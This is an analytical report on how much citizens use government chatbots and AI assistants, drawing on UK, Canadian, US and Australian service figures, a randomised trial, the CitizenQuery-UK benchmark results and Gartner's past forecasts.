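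The percentages are consistent with a group of 45. If 33 of 45 people found Chat useful and 29 were satisfied, the results round to 73% and 64%. This is only mild support, because nearly half of all whole percentages are possible in a group that size.

With only 45 respondents, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 60% to 86% for the 73% figure and 50% to 78% for the 64% figure, so it could be that only half of such users were satisfied. The respondents were also a small part of the 641 people in the pilot, who were all iPhone users because GDS distributed the test version through Apple's system for unreleased apps. People who tried Chat once and lost interest were probably less likely to fill in a survey about it.

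Slow answers seem to be one reason satisfaction isn't higher. GDS asked 144 people to judge answers delivered at different speeds, and they were more satisfied with faster ones. The app itself may be another reason. A reader of the July post pointed out the app's poor ratings in the app stores, and GDS replied that the reviews showed people wanted more personalisation and features that work for them.

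### Two tax offices and a phone line

Larger services give a better idea of how much work a chatbot can handle. Canada's tax agency replaced its rule-based chatbot, Charlie, with one built on a language model in November 2025. Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports the new version's use. Britain's tax agency, HMRC, has published a record of its digital assistant, which matches questions to prepared answers. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) is an audit of the national phone line of the US agency that pays public pensions and disability benefits.

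| Service | Period | Recorded use | Share of contacts | Settled without staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian tax chatbot | 23 February to 30 April 2026 | 445,000 chats | 6% of chats and calls combined | Not published |
| HMRC's digital assistant | April 2024 to early March 2025 | 5.48 million interactions | Not published | At most about 83% |
| US Social Security phone line | October 2024 to September 2025 | 35 million automated calls | 37% of calls | Not published |

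The Canadian 6% would be lower if it counted every kind of contact. For example, it leaves out the more than 14 million people who used the agency's online service to fill in parts of their tax return automatically. The agency also says that the chatbot let users find answers to more than 657,000 questions, but this appears to be the number they asked. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reported that the agency couldn't determine exactly how many questions the new chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. Some chats also have nothing to do with tax. In 2024, the agency classed nearly 180,000 interactions with the old chatbot as "chit chat".

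Charlie cost more than 18 million Canadian dollars over nearly six years, and people started more than seven million conversations with it in that time. That is about $2.60 per conversation, which is cheap if the chat saves a phone call but poor value if the person phones anyway.

HMRC's 83% is an upper limit on how often the assistant gave users what they needed. During the period in the table, 909,000 users moved from the assistant to a webchat with an adviser, about one for every six interactions. Some of the rest may not have got what they needed either, because the assistant offers a transfer only for some subjects, and someone who gave up and phoned HMRC would be counted the same way as someone who left satisfied.

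HMRC also reported that use of the assistant had grown by 18.8% on the previous tax year while transfers to advisers had fallen by 20%, and took the fall as a sign that more people were solving problems themselves. But the figures run only to 6 March, a month before the end of the tax year. If HMRC compared eleven months with twelve, the missing month explains part of the drop, and use grew by more than 18.8% on a like-for-like basis. The assistant then had 6.3 million interactions in 2025–26, and people opened the HMRC app 25 times as often, according to Lanop's *HMRC Continues Simplifying Taxpayer Services with Expanded Digital Guidance* (2026), an accountancy firm's summary of an HMRC progress report.

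In the official record, HMRC names one small risk, that people think chatbots don't help, and argues that more than five million uses a year show that this risk is shrinking. High use doesn't show this, because people who have to go through an assistant to reach an adviser by webchat will use it whatever they think of it. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, its chatbot is similarly the first point of contact for anyone who wants to chat with a member of staff inside a taxpayer's online account.

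The American 37% is by far the highest share, but it covers both a conversational chatbot that answers 74 common questions and the phone line's automated menus for routine requests, such as replacing a Medicare card. The auditors don't report the two separately. These callers had all chosen the phone, so in a survey like Gartner's they would have named it as their first choice, even if a machine then dealt with their call. By June 2026, automation was handling nearly 40% of calls, according to the Social Security Administration (2026).

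"Handled" also doesn't mean that the caller's issue was resolved. Only callers who speak to an employee can take a survey afterwards, and 87% of those who answered it said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The auditors found that between May and September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system before responding to it or completing a task. These calls don't count as handled, but a call might count if the caller answers the chatbot's questions, gets an irrelevant reply and then hangs up.

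### Did the agencies get fewer calls?

Calls to the Canada Revenue Agency dropped sharply. It received more than 6.5 million in the 2026 season, or about 120,000 a day. A year earlier it received more than 12 million, or about 200,000 each weekday, according to its *Continuous service improvement at the CRA*. The two seasons may not cover the same dates, but that can hardly explain a difference of over five million calls.

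The chatbot can't account for much of the drop either. Even if each of its 445,000 chats had replaced a phone call, that would explain only about 8% of it. The true share must be smaller, because people were already using the old chatbot in 2025.

Repeat calls are a more likely explanation. Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) explains that the agency normally receives 25 to 32 million calls a year from only 16 to 17 million callers, because people who can't get through try again. In the autumn of 2025, the agency rehired or kept on more than 1,200 call centre employees. Someone who used to call three times before getting an answer and now gets through on the first try makes two fewer calls, but still wants to speak to a person.

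Social Security's automated phone system took roughly 31 million more calls in 2025 than in the 2024 financial year, but employees handled only around four million fewer. The automated system went from about 300,000 calls a month to almost 2.9 million, while the total number of callers served rose by 65%, to 68 million. Subtracting the automated calls from each year's total leaves about 37 million for employees in 2024 and 33 million in 2025.

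Most of the new automated calls therefore didn't replace calls that employees would have answered. Some may have come from people who would previously have hung up or heard a busy signal, since the agency had installed a phone system with room for many more callers. A new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries also produced a wave of calls early in 2025. Part of the rise may be a counting error, because until April 2025 the agency counted every automated response as a separate call. A person who asked about a lost card and then about the nearest office was counted twice.

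According to the agency, callers' average wait for an employee fell from 34 minutes in 2024 to 8 minutes in the first part of the 2026 financial year. But in July 2025 it began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the phones, and the average wait fell from 13 minutes in June to under 8 in July. The agency also counts people who accept a callback as having waited zero minutes, although in 2025 they waited nearly two hours on average for the call. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, quoted by the advocacy group NCPSSM, has criticised the measure for also leaving out callers once they enter the automated system, whether or not it solves their problem.

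HMRC answered calls faster in 2025–26 than the year before and credits both its digital services and extra money for advisers. It also estimates that its digital services or guidance could have resolved around two thirds of the calls its advisers took. These people phoned even though the guidance and the assistant already existed, which complicates the common use of such figures to argue for more automation. Some won't have known about them, and others had perhaps read the guidance and wanted an official to confirm it.

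### A trial with 5,000 people

A randomised trial can show how a chatbot affects the people who are offered it, which records of use can't do because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began as a unit of the British government, ran such a trial in November 2023 and reported the results in *AI chatbots in public services* (2023). It is still one of the few experiments on the subject, but the chatbots are now three years old, so the results are best read as evidence about earlier chatbots.

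The researchers gave 5,019 people two problems to solve using a government web page. One was about health. In the other, a landlord announces a 35% rent increase three months into a one-year tenancy, and the tenant wants to know whether this is legal. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions on each problem, and the page contained all the answers. One group had only the page. Two groups also had a chatbot in the corner of the screen, which opened by itself after 15 seconds if they ignored it. For the last two groups, the chatbot filled the page, and one of these groups was also shown a warning about the risks of AI.

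Overall, 40% of the people who saw a chatbot sent it a message. The figure was 26% and 31% for the two chatbots in the corner, and around 50% for those that filled the page, so changing the layout nearly doubled use. All these shares are far above GOV.UK Chat's 1.4%, because everyone in the trial had a problem to solve and was shown a chatbot.

People who had access to a chatbot got fewer questions right on average than people who had only the web page, though slightly more of them said the task wasn't challenging. Those who messaged the chatbot took longer and did better than those who ignored it, but the researchers point out that they may have been more careful people. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable, and it suggests that adding a chatbot to a page that already answers the question can distract people or make them read less closely. The researchers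 expected chatbots to be more useful for finding information scattered across a website, which is what GOV.UK Chat does.

Support for government use of AI on problems like these was 63% in the group without a chatbot and between 72% and 77% in the groups that saw one, which include people who didn't use it. Use alone can't plausibly explain the difference. In the two groups with a chatbot in the corner, fewer than a third of people messaged it, but support was about 10 points higher than in the group without one. If only those who messaged it had changed their minds, practically all of them would have had to end up in favour.

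Some people must therefore have become more supportive just from seeing the chatbot. Seeing it work may have made the idea less abstract, or participants may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. Either way, the trial found that a short encounter can improve people's opinion of government chatbots without improving what they learn from them. The researchers didn't ask participants where they would go first with their next problem.

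### Gartner's advice on design

Lacheca bases his recommendations to agencies on his view that the first experience matters most. According to IDM's summary, he advises them to pilot a chatbot with their own staff before citizens see it, design it with groups of citizens, keep its source material in good order, monitor it actively and give people a clear way to reach a member of staff. Gartner has not published evidence that chatbots built this way attract more users, but some of the advice fits the available evidence better than the rest.

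A pilot with staff can catch crude errors at little risk, but it will miss others because officials know the official terms. GDS added Chat's clarifying questions only after members of the public in its web pilot had phrased questions in ways that Chat couldn't answer with confidence. The British experience supports releasing a chatbot to successive small groups of the public more than it supports testing it on staff.

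It is harder to judge whether GDS designed Chat with citizens. It has researched users extensively, including through 99 timed usability tests and a week of diaries from 15 people. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how this research shaped the introductory screens, which explain what Chat is for, warn that it can make mistakes and ask for consent. But watching people use a chatbot doesn't give them a say in what it should do. If citizens had chosen, they might have asked for something other than answers to general questions, such as the adviser with access to their records that some pilot users wanted.

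Most of the evidence for keeping content well maintained comes from accuracy tests, such as the Icelandic one in which old articles left half the questions unanswered. HMRC staff maintain their assistant by reviewing its content and transcripts at least every two weeks and correcting answers that are wrong or match the question badly.

Monitoring has the strongest support, mainly because agencies often neglect it. The IRS collected no feedback from its chatbot's users, Social Security doesn't survey callers who deal only with the automated system, and Canada's tax agency can't tell how many of its chatbot's answers are right. All of them can count conversations, but that count doesn't show whether people got what they needed, so an agency could promote a bad chatbot for years because its use is rising.

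### Passing people on to staff

HMRC's assistant can transfer people to a human adviser. Suppose a woman asks it why her tax code has changed. It looks for a prepared answer, and if her question could mean several things, it offers her a choice. The answer will be general, because she hasn't logged in and the assistant has no information about her. If she asks for an adviser and the subject allows it, she moves to a webchat. The adviser can read what she has already typed, checks her identity and then opens her tax record. The assistant delays her only briefly before she reaches someone who can help, because HMRC answered 95.6% of webchats in 2025–26 after an average wait of 1 minute and 21 seconds.

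GOV.UK Chat can't yet transfer users to an adviser, so anyone who needs one has to find the right department and start again. GDS plans to build a transfer, which will probably be harder than it was for HMRC. HMRC had to link an assistant only to its own advisers, while GOV.UK covers the whole of government. In Canada, people can chat with staff only from inside their online account, so someone who uses the chatbot on the agency's public web pages because she can't get into her account has to phone.

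A bad hand-off from a chatbot to an employee can be worse than none. John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called the agency for his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later claim back. KFF Health News reports that a chatbot took the call and kept giving him stock answers to other questions. Pressing keys had no effect, and he reached an employee only after the chatbot seemed to malfunction. McGing knew the agency and kept trying, but a caller who didn't know whether it could help might have given up.

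We can't tell from one case how common this is, but it shows why the total number of transfers is a poor target. HMRC calls its 20% drop in transfers a positive, which is true if people no longer need an adviser. But transfers would also drop if an agency hid the option to reach its staff.

### People without a smartphone and people who need a person

To use GOV.UK Chat, people need a smartphone and must sign in to the app. After the launch, a reader asked the Government Digital Service what it had designed for people who had no smartphone or whose phone had been hacked. It replied that anyone with a browser can read the information on the website, and that it planned to explore a web version of Chat for them. This is a reasonable answer for people with a laptop, but neither option helps people who are offline.

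Others have a phone but lack the confidence to use the chat. GDS has made it work with large text and screen readers, and its next task is to help people with little or no experience of AI ask their first question. Many of them won't know what they can type, or that an ordinary sentence will do. If this help works, it should bring in some of the people who, like 57% of Gartner's respondents, have never used a government assistant.

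Some people will still need to speak to a person, and HMRC accepts that digital services aren't always right for everyone. A chatbot can help these people by answering enough simple questions to shorten the queue, but only if the agency keeps its staff. Between October 2024 and June 2025, while its automated system was expanding, Social Security lost 13% of the employees who answered its national phone line. It then had to borrow staff from local offices that also serve visitors in person.

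Demand for advisers can also peak when the chatbot is most useful. HMRC's assistant is available around the clock, including on Saturday 31 January 2026, the deadline for British tax returns. HMRC specially opened its helplines that day, and its advisers answered about 10,400 calls and more than 5,400 webchats.

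## Do people ask general AI assistants about government instead?

Someone with a tax question can ask ChatGPT, or search Google and read the AI summary above the results, instead of using HMRC's assistant or helpline. Neither ChatGPT nor Google is a government channel, so a survey like Gartner's probably wouldn't count either. If that person then files a return on HMRC's website, they may well name the website as their first choice.

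People can therefore want answers from AI without wanting a government chatbot. Similarly, the company customers Gartner surveyed used outside AI tools about three times as often as companies' own chatbots.

### How common are chatbots and AI summaries?

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and about 24% use one at least once a day. Sixty percent read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, so many people already ask them private and serious questions.

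They do this despite doubts about privacy. In the same survey, 71% expected increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, at least 20% of adults, or about two in five users, must both use them and expect their information to become less secure. Among those who don't use chatbots, 54% called concern about their personal information a major reason, while 60% said the same of not being interested.

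British figures are similar. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 54% used AI tools (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). The figure a year earlier was 31%, according to the Government Digital Service, but Ofcom changed its methods in between, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Three quarters of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes.

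Most people who see AI summaries haven't looked for them. According to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search*, about 30% of UK searches show one, usually because the search service has added it. Someone could therefore tell a survey that they would never ask a chatbot about housing benefit, but still read an AI summary about it.

Traditional search is still more common than AI search. Which? found that 24% of UK adults use AI search tools at least a few times a week, compared with 82% for traditional search engines. Age makes much more difference to AI use than it did to self-service in the British contact centre survey. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) found that 61% of Americans under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. An agency that mainly serves pensioners will probably notice the shift to AI assistants later than one that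 pays student loans.

### How many people ask about government?

There is little evidence on this. Pew didn't ask about it, and no public survey seems to have asked people whether they would first try a general AI assistant or a government website, phone line or chatbot. Existing figures measure only whether people have used AI for something related to government.

The highest figure comes from Australia, one of the ten countries in Gartner's survey. The consultancy Publicis Sapient (2025) surveyed 5,250 people and reported that 21% of Australians use generative AI to find information about government services. Publicis Sapient advises governments on digital services, so it has an interest in showing that citizens are ahead of their governments. Comms Room's *Study reveals trust gap in Australia's digital government experience* reports that when the same survey asked where people turn first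 for help with major life events, the most common answers were friends and family (55%), Google (42%) and government websites (34%).

In PayIt's July 2026 survey in the United States, 12.4% said they had discovered online government services through AI-assisted search. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, describes this as a share of the 815 respondents who had recently dealt with an agency online, while PayIt describes it as a share of all respondents. If MeriTalk is right, that is about 101 people, or just under 10% of the full sample. Presumably, all of them went on to use an official site after finding it through AI.

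Some people also take difficult problems to a chatbot. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (JUSTICE, 2026) reports a survey of 3,287 people across the UK, conducted with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with an AI chatbot, often about housing, employment or debt. Many of these disputes were not with government, but they resemble the stopped housing benefit much more than the address change, and people say they want a person for problems like these. A chatbot may be attractive here because it is free, available at night and impartial, and people who use one can still phone the council the next morning.

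According to OpenAI figures reported in Government Technology (2026), ChatGPT received four times as many tax-related queries in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. About a third concerned earnings and withholdings, and 30% concerned filing forms and using tax software. OpenAI did not give the number of queries, and part of the growth must come from ChatGPT having more users, who also use it more often.

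None of this shows that people prefer general assistants to government ones. In Gartner's survey, up to 43% of citizens had used a government assistant at some point, about twice the share of Australians who ask generative AI about government services. The comparison favors government chatbots, because governments have had them for over a decade and often put them in front of people who wanted something else. Even so, it shows that ChatGPT's overall popularity is a poor guide to how many people ask it about their taxes.

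### What web traffic shows

Records of website visits could settle some of this, but governments have published few numbers. The Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026) reports about 1 billion visits to the site that year, around two thirds of them from search engines. It also reports a "noticeable increase" in visits from AI sites, with ChatGPT sending the most, but gives no figure.

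Even a precise figure would be too low, because it would leave out everyone who read an answer and never clicked a link. Designers at the UK's Department for Education have seen signs of this. In *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026), they describe their pages appearing more often in AI-assisted search while visits level off or fall. Pew data from 900 Americans, reported in TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*, fit this pattern. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a search page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to one without.

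If 30% of the searches that might lead to GOV.UK now show a summary, and each summary cuts clicks by almost half, a rough estimate is that GOV.UK would lose about 14% of its visits from search, or 9% of all its visits. The loss could be smaller, because people may already have been less likely to click on a result in the searches that now show summaries. It could also be larger if questions about benefits and tax produce summaries more often than searches in general.

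### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

In February 2026, the Open Data Institute, a London organisation that works on access to data, released a large test of how well AI assistants answer questions about government. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from GOV.UK.

The researchers copied 2,781 pages from the site and gave them to Qwen 2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each page, Qwen wrote questions from invented people of different ages, incomes, education levels and parts of the UK, along with the answers the page supports. AI-written questions tend to be tidier than human ones, so the researchers had Qwen imitate the style of real forum posts, mostly from Reddit. Most of the questions are about how to do something, such as make a claim. Three people checked a sample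 of 100 question-answer pairs.

Seven models then answered 7,355 of the questions, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. The scoring had three steps:

1. A small AI classifier picked out refusals, including answers in which the model admitted that it didn't know. An answer with a warning attached still counted as an answer.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each remaining answer into separate claims. It had already split the expected answers in the same way.
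3. The same model checked each claim against the expected answer.

The score combines precision (P) and recall (R), both of which the GOV.UK Chat team also measures, using the formula 2PR/(P + R). Recall can't exceed 1, however many supported claims the model makes. If the expected answer has four facts and the model makes six claims, three of them supported, precision is 0.5 (three of six claims), recall is 0.75 (three of four facts) and the score is 0.6. A separate measure of length is the number of claims minus the number of expected facts.

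| Model | Mean score | Median score | Refusals | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
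| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Typical answers scored well, but every model's mean is below its median because some answers were very poor. The gap is widest for OpenAI's models. ChatGPT 5.2's mean and spread are consistent with scores close to zero on one answer in seven and about 0.95 on the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median but far fewer very poor answers, which would make it the safer choice for questions about benefits. The wide gap appears in all five OpenAI models, though, so how the test handled their answers may be partly responsible.

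The models almost never refused to answer. The classifier wrongly marks about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal, so most of the refusal rates in the table are indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, GOV.UK Chat doesn't answer about 12% of the questions within its scope. The Open Data Institute argues that for questions like these, no advice is better than bad advice. That is right for someone who would otherwise ask an expert, but less clear if they would just guess.

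The answers were also long. When the researchers showed the models three examples of concise answers, six of the eleven gave shorter answers, but five of those six scored lower, mostly by small amounts.

I would be careful with the scores. The expected answers averaged only about 80 words, and Claude 4.5 Haiku made almost 17 more claims per answer than they contained. A mean score of 0.87 is possible only if the marking model accepted at least three quarters of its claims on average, so it must often have accepted more claims than the expected answer had facts to support them. Either many claims repeated the same fact in different words, or the marking was lenient. Majithia and colleagues found close agreement between the marking model and human judgement in a sample of 100 outputs, but the arithmetic suggests that the benchmark is better for comparing models than for measuring how often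 they are right. The scores also can't be compared with the 90% accuracy that Trendall reports for GOV.UK Chat, because the government's assessors judge whole answers rather than individual claims.

It's also hard to say what the results mean for someone using an assistant today. All eleven models are now old, and several were small or cheap versions when the researchers tested them. They evidently answered without web search, which the researchers left to future work. A model without search won't have a benefit rate that changed after its training, while an assistant that searches can find the new rate on GOV.UK. The models' age and lack of search both suggest that current assistants do better. But each test question came from a page that contains its answer, while real people ask questions that span several pages or leave out the one fact that matters, like the pensioner who didn't mention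 any other income.

### Tests of live assistants

For *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and travel to six tools that people actually use, including ones that search the web, in September 2025. Experts marked the answers, and scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. The scores also cover clarity, usefulness and suitable warnings, so 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were wrong.

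Two of the mistakes concerned government rules. The researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave investment advice without correcting the figure, so someone who followed the advice could have paid in £5,000 too much. When asked about claiming a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and companies that charge for the same thing. GOV.UK Chat uses only GOV.UK pages, so it doesn't link to such companies.

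A general assistant can still be more accurate than the official source. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors put six tax questions to Charlie, the tax agency's old chatbot, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the public tools answered five. With only six questions, that difference could be due to chance. But the auditors also made 167 test calls to the agency's phone staff, who accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes and a little over half of those about benefits and business taxes.

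Staff did much better on questions about a caller's own account. In a sample of recorded calls, they accurately answered 93% of these questions about individual taxes and 98% about benefits. A general assistant has no access to the agency's records, so it can't answer these questions unless the person supplies the details.

### Write for assistants, test them or run your own?

Governments can make their pages easier for assistants to use. The Department for Education suggests checking whether a paragraph is still accurate on its own. For example, if a page gives the rule on winter fuel payments in one paragraph and the income limit in another, an assistant may pick up only the rule. Putting both in the same sentence would prevent that. MeriTalk reports that PayIt also recommends clear structure and schema markup, which labels the parts of a page for software.

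This is cheap, helps people who read the page themselves, and may reach a lot of people. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that US government sites made up 6% of the sources in Google's AI summaries, compared with 2% of ordinary search results. But an agency can't make an assistant use its pages, or use them properly. Which? found that Copilot cited one of Which?'s own pages but then relied on other research.

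Better pages also don't help people who don't know what to ask an assistant. The education ministry's designers give the example of a teenager leaving school who has never heard of T Levels, a technical qualification. A good website can show her options she didn't know about, but they think an assistant will answer only the question she types. That seems too pessimistic, because current assistants can list options if she asks what to do after school, though she would still have to ask. One reader of their post objected that falling traffic might mean people want short answers. That is probably true of many visitors, and it makes the wording of each paragraph more important.

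The second option is to test what assistants tell people. The ministry's team hadn't tried this by March 2026 but expected it to become routine. An agency could take a few hundred questions from its call centre, put them to the most popular assistants every month with web search switched on, and have its own experts mark the answers. If several assistants made the same mistake, the agency's page would probably be the cause. If only one did, the agency could report it to the company. This test would be more informative than CitizenQuery-UK because it would use real questions and current assistants. Its main weakness is that answers vary with the wording and the user, so a good result wouldn't guarantee the next person a good answer.

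Testing also takes staff time, and some officials may feel that checking ChatGPT's answers is OpenAI's job. OpenAI is partly responsible, but the agency knows the rules best and will have to deal with the people who file the wrong form.

The third option is a government's own chatbot. Canada tried one called AI Answers on the sign-in page for its online accounts. It searched for and downloaded current government web pages for each question, and blocked questions that contained personal information. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) built it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with separate instructions for ten institutions. The Government of Canada (2025) reported that 88% of the feedback was positive and that 22% of those who gave feedback no longer needed to call or visit. Both figures cover only users who chose to leave feedback.

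People who were only trying to sign in asked AI Answers about work permits, pensions and other services, which suggests that people will use a chatbot placed where many of them already go, even if they wouldn't choose it first. With its own chatbot, a government can also control the sources and see which questions go unanswered. But for general questions, that chatbot competes with assistants that half the population already uses and that can read the same public pages. It has a clear advantage only if it can do something they can't, such as look up a claim or transfer the person to the official handling it, and most government chatbots don't do this yet.

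So I think most agencies should improve and test their pages first. That work will still be useful if an agency later builds a chatbot that retrieves official pages, because the chatbot will need good pages to draw on.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

With all three options, a wrong answer mostly harms the person who asked. Someone who pays too much into an ISA on ChatGPT's advice has broken HMRC's rules just as if she had misread them herself. When OpenAI published its figures on tax questions, it noted that ChatGPT isn't meant to replace professional advice. The agency's staff also have to correct the mistake, but the agency can point out that the advice came from somebody else.

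The terms of GOV.UK Chat make users responsible for checking its answers, and the Canada Revenue Agency tells users of its chatbot, "Use this information at your own risk." A person with a saved answer from a tax agency's chatbot probably has a better argument for leniency than someone with an answer from ChatGPT, but neither chatbot's terms guarantee leniency.

An agency could change this by waiving penalties for anyone who gave its chatbot the relevant facts and acted on the answer in good faith. The person would still owe the tax. The agency would lose money whenever the chatbot was wrong, so it would have a strong reason to test the chatbot and probably to make it refuse more questions. The waiver would also give people a reason to ask the official chatbot instead of ChatGPT. For most general questions, they don't have one now.

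## Why do officials expect conversational AI to matter, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Officials may expect conversational AI to become important even though few people choose chatbots today, because the channels people do choose are often slow, confusing or closed. The UK government made this case when it launched GOV.UK Chat.

### The case for investing

Every day, HMRC handles about 100,000 calls and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency handles about 45,000 letters, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review*. Someone moving home has to contact 10 separate organisations. The average adult spends a week and a half a year dealing with government bureaucracy.

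Part of that time goes on working out which rules apply. A new mother who wants to know what help she can get may need guidance from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department, somewhere among 80,000 pages. The Government Digital Service uses a question like hers to explain what GOV.UK Chat is for. A chatbot built on a language model can combine the three departments' guidance at any hour, even if no official foresaw her question. It can also answer in more languages than most offices could staff. Greece's assistant, mAigov, supports all 24 official EU languages, according to van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues' *eGovernment Benchmark 2026* (2026).

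Chatbots might also help people find benefits they don't know exist. In its launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government argued that people near retirement often miss out on money because they haven't heard of a benefit or find the process daunting. Someone who has never heard of Pension Credit, a top-up for people on low incomes, won't phone about it or search for it by name, but they can tell a chatbot that they are about to retire and ask what they might be entitled to.

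A chatbot can be worth having even if few people choose it first. Suppose GOV.UK Chat could answer half of HMRC's callers, the most the government expects, and one in five of those people used it instead of waiting on hold. HMRC would then get 90,000 calls a day instead of 100,000, and its advisers would have more time for complicated cases.

Officials also have some reason to think that people would like the newer software more than their current preferences suggest. People who used GOV.UK Chat told the Government Digital Service that it felt more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be. If low expectations are common, some people who would be happy with it have never tried it.

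Some of the government's figures support new technology in general more than they support chatbots. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament in January 2025 that failure to adopt new technology costs the taxpayer £45 billion a year and that 47% of central government services still rely on methods such as phone calls or paper forms (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A chatbot that explains a paper form doesn't remove the work of processing it. Horton cites a 2024 estimate that central government handles about a billion transactions with citizens a year, of which about 143 million (14%) are highly automatable.

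Service at any hour also depends on having the right phone. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that the app needs an iPhone 8 or later, or a phone running at least Android 10. Everyone is supposed to check the links in Chat's answers, but Android users who navigate with an external keyboard couldn't select them individually, according to the app's accessibility statement from March 2026.

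### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner has been predicting the spread of AI in government services since at least 2019.

| Published | Forecast | Due by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | People will complete 30% of government service interactions at least partly through an AI chatbot or assistant | 2021 |
| March 2024 | Less than 25% of government organisations will offer citizens services that use generative AI | 2027 |
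| September 2025 | 60% of government agencies will use AI agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens | 2029 |
| March 2026 | At least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions | 2028 |

Only the first deadline has passed. Lacheca, who wrote the 2026 chatbot report, also made that forecast. Gartner doesn't seem to have published a result for it, and nobody counts all the world's dealings with governments, so the best available check is whether 30% is plausible in places that have some data.

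### Did chatbots reach 30% by 2021?

Services Australia runs the country's welfare payments and its public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It handled more than 452 million transactions in the year to June 2021, 82% of them digital, according to its *2020–21 Annual Report*. Chatbots or voice assistants would have had to play a part in about 136 million of those transactions to reach 30%.

They almost certainly didn't. iTnews' *Services Australia chatbot use soars 600 percent during COVID* reports that the agency's digital assistants received five million inquiries in about five weeks of 2020, when the pandemic put huge numbers of people out of work. If that rate had lasted all year, the total would have been 52 million, or about 12% of transactions, and 14% with the 12 million calls in which voice recognition confirmed the caller's identity. But a rise of 600% means that use was normally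 a seventh as high, about 7 million inquiries a year, or less than 2% of transactions.

Even this rough check depends on what the agency counts as a transaction. Services Australia's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) lists 1.2 billion online transactions, more than three times the number of digital transactions reported a year earlier. Demand is very unlikely to have tripled in a year, so the agency probably counted different things in the two reports. Chatbot use at the pandemic rate would be about 4% of the 1.2 billion. The later report's summary lists calls, visits and online transactions, but not chatbot use.

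Another check is Gartner's finding that 57% of citizens had still never used a government conversational assistant in 2025. If everyone deals with government about equally often, the other 43% would have had to use an assistant for 70% of their interactions in 2021 to bring the overall share to 30%. That isn't credible, since hardly any of them put a chatbot first even in 2025.

The forecast could still be right if it counted software that listens to a call and suggests answers to the employee, which Lacheca listed among the conversational channels. Callers would not know that AI was involved, so no survey of citizens would detect it. But few contact centres can have had such software by 2021, and a forecast that counted it would not have helped an agency decide whether to buy a chatbot.

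### Plans ran ahead of deployment

In the same 2019 article, Lacheca reported that 72% of government respondents to a Gartner survey were deploying conversational platforms or planned to within one to three years. Gartner (2021) later found that 26% had deployed a chatbot or conversational agent and a further 59% expected to have done so within three years. Only 166 people answered the 2021 survey, so the 95% confidence interval for the 26% figure is roughly 19% to 33%. If all the plans reported in 2021 had been carried out, 85% of these organisations would have had a chatbot by spring 2024.

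European data suggest that many of the plans were delayed or never carried out. In November 2025, van der Linden and colleagues had trained members of the public visit hundreds of government portals for an annual assessment prepared for the European Commission. Only 23% of the portals offered live support from an AI chatbot, down from 26% a year earlier, though stricter classification explains most of the fall.

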